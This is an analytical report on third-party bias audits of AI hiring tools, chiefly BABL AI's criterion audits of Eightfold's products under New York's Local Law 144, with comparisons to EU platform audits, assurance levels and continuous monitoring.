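Eightfold's AI Interviewer uses one language model to question candidates and another to score the transcripts. Eightfold had too little real data to compare racial groups, so it used a language model to play the candidates. According to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), the model took on 12 personas, such as "competent", "anxious" and "evasive". Only the candidates' names indicated their race or gender. The test included 238 synthetic interviews for each racial group, and the lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.963.

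This design can show whether a name affects the scoring model's output, but not whether the product treats real people from different groups equally, because their accents, vocabulary and experience may also differ. For example, changing only the names would not reveal whether the product makes more mistakes when transcribing speech in some accents.

BABL AI passed the tool but added an "Emphasis of Matter", a paragraph that draws readers' attention to something important without changing the opinion. It warns that the synthetic interviews may differ from real ones, which makes the results more uncertain. The warning is clear and prominent, but the overall result is the same "pass" that the Matching Model received based on millions of real applications. Someone who sees only the result would not know that this tool was tested on synthetic interviews.

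The comparison by gender used real interviews with 1,250 men and 395 women, and the ratio for women was 0.990. Eightfold also tested for age, which the law does not require. Applicants over 40 had a higher scoring rate than younger applicants, whose ratio was 0.902. However, Eightfold inferred people's ages, and the older group had only 121 people.

### How the method changed

In 2023, BABL AI called its method a "process audit" and defined it as a check for sufficient evidence that an organisation had managed the risks of its AI. By 2025, the firm called it a "criterion audit" and cited the paper by Lam and colleagues. The auditor's formal opinion hardly changed, although the new name suggests a more direct judgment of whether the tool meets a law or standard. In both years, the opinion covered the vendor's "bias testing and results".

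The 2025 reports also reorganise the 14 criteria into 11, with five on disparate impact and three each on governance and risk assessment. Some requirements are stricter or clearer. The auditee must now show that its calculations are accurate, describe improvements since any earlier BABL AI audit, and assign each risk a severity, probability and priority.

The new criteria no longer limit the age of the data, although the test itself must still be less than a year old. Dropping the limit resolves the ambiguity in the 2023 audit but also removes a safeguard, and Eightfold's 2025 audit again used 24 months of data. The new criteria also omit the specific rules for test data, which had required the auditee to show that its historical data were insufficient. Eightfold still gave that reason for using synthetic interviews, a case where the rules would have been particularly useful.

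### What a pass certifies

No BABL AI report with a failing result appears to be public. The firm's procedure may be one reason. Its 2023 and 2025 reports say the auditor drafts a report and certifies the algorithm if the auditee passes, but they describe no report for an auditee that fails. The 2024 paper calls for publishing the outcome either way. The firm adopted the paper's name for the method but did not change this part of its procedure.

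The run of passes may have other explanations. BABL AI screens prospective auditees for readiness, vendors can correct problems during an audit, and a vendor with a poor result has little reason to publicise it. The published reports therefore cannot show how often tools fail or how hard the audit is to pass.

A pass means that, in BABL AI's opinion, the vendor's testing and documentation met the criteria in all material respects. BABL AI states in its reports that it did not certify the tool as "bias-free", and it adds in the later ones that the audit does not address compliance with any law other than Local Law 144. It also does not decide whether Local Law 144 applies to the tool.

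Vendors differ in how they describe this result. Eightfold AI's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias* (2026) states that no audit can certify a model as bias-free. Pymetrics tells employers in its guide that its audit findings ensure "that our tools are fair and unbiased", although the attached report states that it does not certify this.

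## How has the framework been received, and do its conditions hold?

Few published works discuss the criterion audit at length. Two papers from FAccT, the conference where it first appeared, discuss parts of it. Most of the evidence on whether its conditions can hold comes from studies of New York's law, which examine auditors, employers and the city rather than the framework itself.

### Two papers that use it

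In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) name Lam and colleagues' framework as one of two notable end-to-end frameworks for AI audits, and say their own builds on both. They prefer the word "assurance" to "audit". In their usage, an audit looks for faults in a system's results after release, while assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout development and helps the organisation improve.

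The contrast doesn't fit the criterion audit well, since BABL AI's New York criteria already cover governance and risk assessment. The larger difference is the assessor's role. Kim and colleagues' assessor interviews everyone from managers to affected communities, grades each stage of development from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommends how to reach the next grade. On a later visit, the assessor checks whether the organisation followed the advice, and so is partly judging their own recommendations. Lam and colleagues preferred indirect verification to avoid much the same problem.

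The lowest overall grade, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", improves on BABL AI's three outcomes by serving as the disclaimer they lack.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. They interviewed four employees of a large private firm about a document-tagging tool it had already retired, and seven people about a housing allocation tool that a public agency was still testing. The interviews revealed problems with both. A manager said the firm had built the tagging tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and an end user at the housing agency had no way to learn how the model affected people. But the team collected no data, model results or documentation from either system, so the pilots tested only half of a method meant to cover both process and outcomes. Nobody from the affected communities took part. The team had also used the first pilot to design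 the grading scale.

Six outside experts heard a ten-minute presentation of the framework. Most found it sound and expected it to be usable, though one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with voluntarily submitting to third-party assurance. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts, and the accounting firm PwC sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work. The researchers reasonably call their evidence exploratory.

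The other paper, *Auditing the Audits*, is more critical of BABL AI's practice. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the New York bias audits they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. BABL AI produced 16% of the reports. They cite Lam and colleagues when recommending that auditors reach a clear determination and examine the organisation's internal governance, but they want published guidelines for turning results into a verdict. They criticise one auditor for declaring that tools had "passed" when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit by that firm with a failing result. Their references show that the firm is BABL AI and that the criticised audits are of Eightfold's Matching Model.

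To see how much missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that every applicant of unknown group belonged to the group in question. The group's true selection rate then lies between two bounds:

selected ÷ (known + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 known women and half of the men, and the gender of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all 100 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 22.5% to 72.5%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.45, compared with the reported 0.90. On this kind of assumption, 70% of the ratios in the sample could fall below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic. When they distributed the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%, which is still too high to ignore.

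They also point to two BABL AI audits of products from HackerRank, which sells tests for programmers. One used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. In the other case, the 2024 audit appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audit, so repeating the audit may have added little.

### Can clients shop for a lenient auditor?

Lam and colleagues warned about opinion shopping, in which a client looks for the auditor most likely to give a favourable opinion. In 2024 almost nothing stopped an audit firm from winning business by making its audits easy to pass. Lam and colleagues expected auditors in New York to be only as independent as the law required.

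That minimum turned out to be low. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that another department of the same company counted as independent. Two interviewees pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Others thought that working closely with clients led to better data and therefore better audits.

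One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's guidance left so much freedom over data that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows with excellent results, though the auditor said their own firm would never do so. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

These accounts show that opinion shopping was possible, but not that it happened. Gerchick and colleagues leave the question out of their study, but some of their data are relevant. They matched 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024, and the auditor was the same in almost all of these pairs. There was therefore little switching among these pairs, but a client could have chosen a lenient auditor the first time.

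New York is also a poor place to look for lenient auditing, because an employer can comply without passing the audit and gains little from an easy pass. Employers would have a much stronger incentive to seek a lenient auditor under a law that banned tools that failed. A proper test would give several auditors the same tool and records. In the closest case so far, a second firm, BLDS, audited Morgan Stanley's use of Eightfold's model in 2023 and 2024. The data it used would differ from the pooled data that BABL AI reviewed, so different results would not show which auditor was more lenient.

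### What the law leaves to employers

A criterion audit can require only as much as the standard it is based on. Lam and colleagues say that audits have no force if the law is vague and become checklists if it is too restrictive. They criticize New York's law for setting detailed rules on disclosing impact ratios without requiring any reduction in bias.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the first large survey of employers, suggests a more basic problem. In the study, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices telling applicants about an automated tool from 13 (3%).

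The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers an automated tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same model and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer with no published audit might have no covered tool, be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it prefers to keep private. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that don't, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

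Some employers have good reason not to publish an audit. At the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation, and assuming one violation a day, a year without an audit would cost $547,500. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might supply evidence for it. Published results are therefore probably better than average. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 ratios that Wright's team collected were above 0.8.

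This is compatible with Gerchick and colleagues' own finding that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, because one audit can report many ratios. If an audit reports 20 and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one such ratio is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. This is only a rough check, because the ratios within an audit are related.

Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted told Groves and colleagues that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow its definition of an automated tool. Some of the researchers belonged to civil society groups that had commented on the rules, so they were not neutral observers. The text of the rules still supports the study's point about employers' discretion.

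### Who checks the auditors and employers?

Finally, Lam and colleagues warn that audits need an oversight system, with bodies that certify standards, accredit auditors and enforce the law. In New York, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

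Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, which carries out bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's complaint line, and most never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found little non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication.

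All 32 companies had published audits, so the sample leaves out every employer that published nothing. The 17 possible violations found even in this group are worrying, but nobody has established that they were actual violations, and several may concern the same company.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint procedures, technical help with reviewing audits, and checks that employers repeat the audits every year. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, to study why so few people complain, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. These refusals matter because job applicants often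 cannot tell that a tool scored them.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the department has this power and rarely uses it. If the Comptroller is right, some of what researchers blamed on the law was the city's choice.

The failures in New York have different causes, and better auditing would solve only some of them:

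| Problem | Main cause | Could a better audit method help? |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers their tools | Law | No |
| Employers may use a tool whatever its impact ratio | Law | Slightly: the auditor can demand a justification |
| Complaints do not reach the department | Enforcement | No |
| Auditors need no accreditation | Law and profession | Partly: firms can set their own requirements |
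| Demographic data are missing | Data collection | Partly: the auditor can report bounds |
| An auditor can choose favourable data | Law and method | Yes: a standard can say how to select data |
| Printed rates do not match printed counts | Method | Yes: the auditor can recalculate them |

The last problem is also found in audits other than Eightfold's 2025 report, which gave a wrong ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants, even though the same table listed all three figures.

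Low publication rates are therefore weak evidence against the criterion audit as a method. But Lam and colleagues made accredited auditors and standardised criteria part of its definition, and New York had neither. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed came from fields such as software engineering, social statistics and occupational psychology, and they relied on a mix of internal and external codes of practice. An audit in New York could therefore satisfy BABL AI's criteria without meeting the firm's own definition of a criterion audit.

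### Platform audits in the European Union

Platform audits under the Digital Services Act test the framework with stronger rules. They must give reasonable assurance using a method based on ISAE 3000. Brown considers the result a success for the assurance structure because the engagements were coherent and auditors understood what they had to report. Most requirements concerned procedures, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk and followed its own policies. The large accounting firms could handle these, but they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, where criteria were missing.

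BABL AI had lobbied for the Commission's approach, so Brown is partly judging his own firm's advice. He gives no figures or individual cases from the audits, and his account needs checking against an independent study of the published reports.

ISAE 3000 itself requires suitable criteria, so an auditor without them cannot use the rest of the standard to give reasonable assurance about an algorithm's behaviour. This is a difficulty for his argument, which compares the standard to a container that was ready before its contents. Because each audit firm devised its own criteria, two platforms could also receive the same opinion after quite different tests.

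The missing criteria are the first of three problems that Brown regards as unsolved. Another is how to gather evidence about systems whose outputs vary. A chatbot that gives a prohibited answer 1% of the time will still give none in 300 runs about one time in twenty. Repeating the same inputs isn't enough either. An auditor who scores ten candidates 100 times each gets 1,000 results but learns very little about an eleventh candidate. Auditors need to sample a range of people or questions and run each one repeatedly, but no standard yet specifies how many of each are enough.

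The third problem is finding auditors who understand both assurance and AI. Several organisations now offer certificates. The UK government has set aside £11 million for an AI assurance innovation fund and plans a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession. Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to study whether independent organisations could verify AI systems, including which measures of risk they could use. Brown thinks such efforts should start from existing assurance standards. That would save work on independence and reporting, but the commission would still have to decide what to measure.

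### AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by the auditor's access, the scope of the work and how far the auditor relies on the company's statements. These levels differ from limited and reasonable assurance, which describe how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor accepts.

An audit can rank high on one scale and low on the other. An auditor might give reasonable assurance that a vendor calculated its impact ratios correctly, after checking every row of a dataset the vendor supplied. That conclusion would be well supported but narrow, and it would depend on the vendor's honesty about the data, so it should rank low on the Assurance Levels. Conversely, an auditor with access to a company's models and internal records might have only enough time to support limited assurance. Readers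 would learn more from a report that stated both ratings than from one that stated either alone. BABL AI's hiring reports name their assurance level, but readers cannot tell from the word "reasonable" how much of the evidence came from the vendor.

The Assurance Levels' emphasis on company statements also addresses the rubber-stamping objection more directly than the criterion audit does. The levels give a company credit for letting the auditor verify more for themselves, which the definition of a criterion audit does not.

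### One audit or continuous monitoring?

Brundage and colleagues also call for continuous monitoring, because an AI system can change soon after an audit. In 2026, the Australian financial regulator APRA similarly criticised banks, insurers and pension funds for relying on occasional, sample-based checks of models that change and degrade.

Suppose an audit in January finds that a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.90, and an update in March lowers the ratio to 0.70. Under New York's yearly cycle, the employer could keep displaying the January result until the following January. Calculating the ratio monthly would reveal the drop within weeks.

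In *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (Brown, 2026), BABL AI's chief executive accepts that a single audit goes out of date. He argues that monitoring still depends on one, because the monitor is itself software that may be wrong. Someone independent has to check that it measures the right things and uses sensible thresholds. For example, a monitor that counted hiring scores equal to the median as above it would repeat that mistake every month.

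A January 2026 technical specification from ETSI, a European standards body, supports Brown. It describes a process that continuously collects evidence about an AI system, compares it with set thresholds and updates the system's compliance status. Before this begins, people must translate the legal requirements into measurements, and stakeholders must review and approve the result. They repeat the review only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. If an outside auditor is involved, the auditor must verify or formally accept this groundwork.

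This is a good argument against replacing auditors with software, but a weaker defence of the yearly audits that BABL AI sells, because it moves the auditor's main task from auditing the AI system to auditing the monitor. It also leaves open who decides whether a change is significant enough to need a new review, and if the company decides, it has a reason to call most changes minor.

Brown says the chain of checks has to end with a qualified, independent professional. But the 2024 paper he co-wrote cites auditing scholar Michael Power's warning about a "regress of mistrust", in which people who stop trusting organisations and rely on auditors instead soon need someone to audit the auditors. Financial auditing limits this regress through licensing, inspection and legal liability. AI auditors are subject to much less of this, so ending the chain with a professional's signature is less secure.
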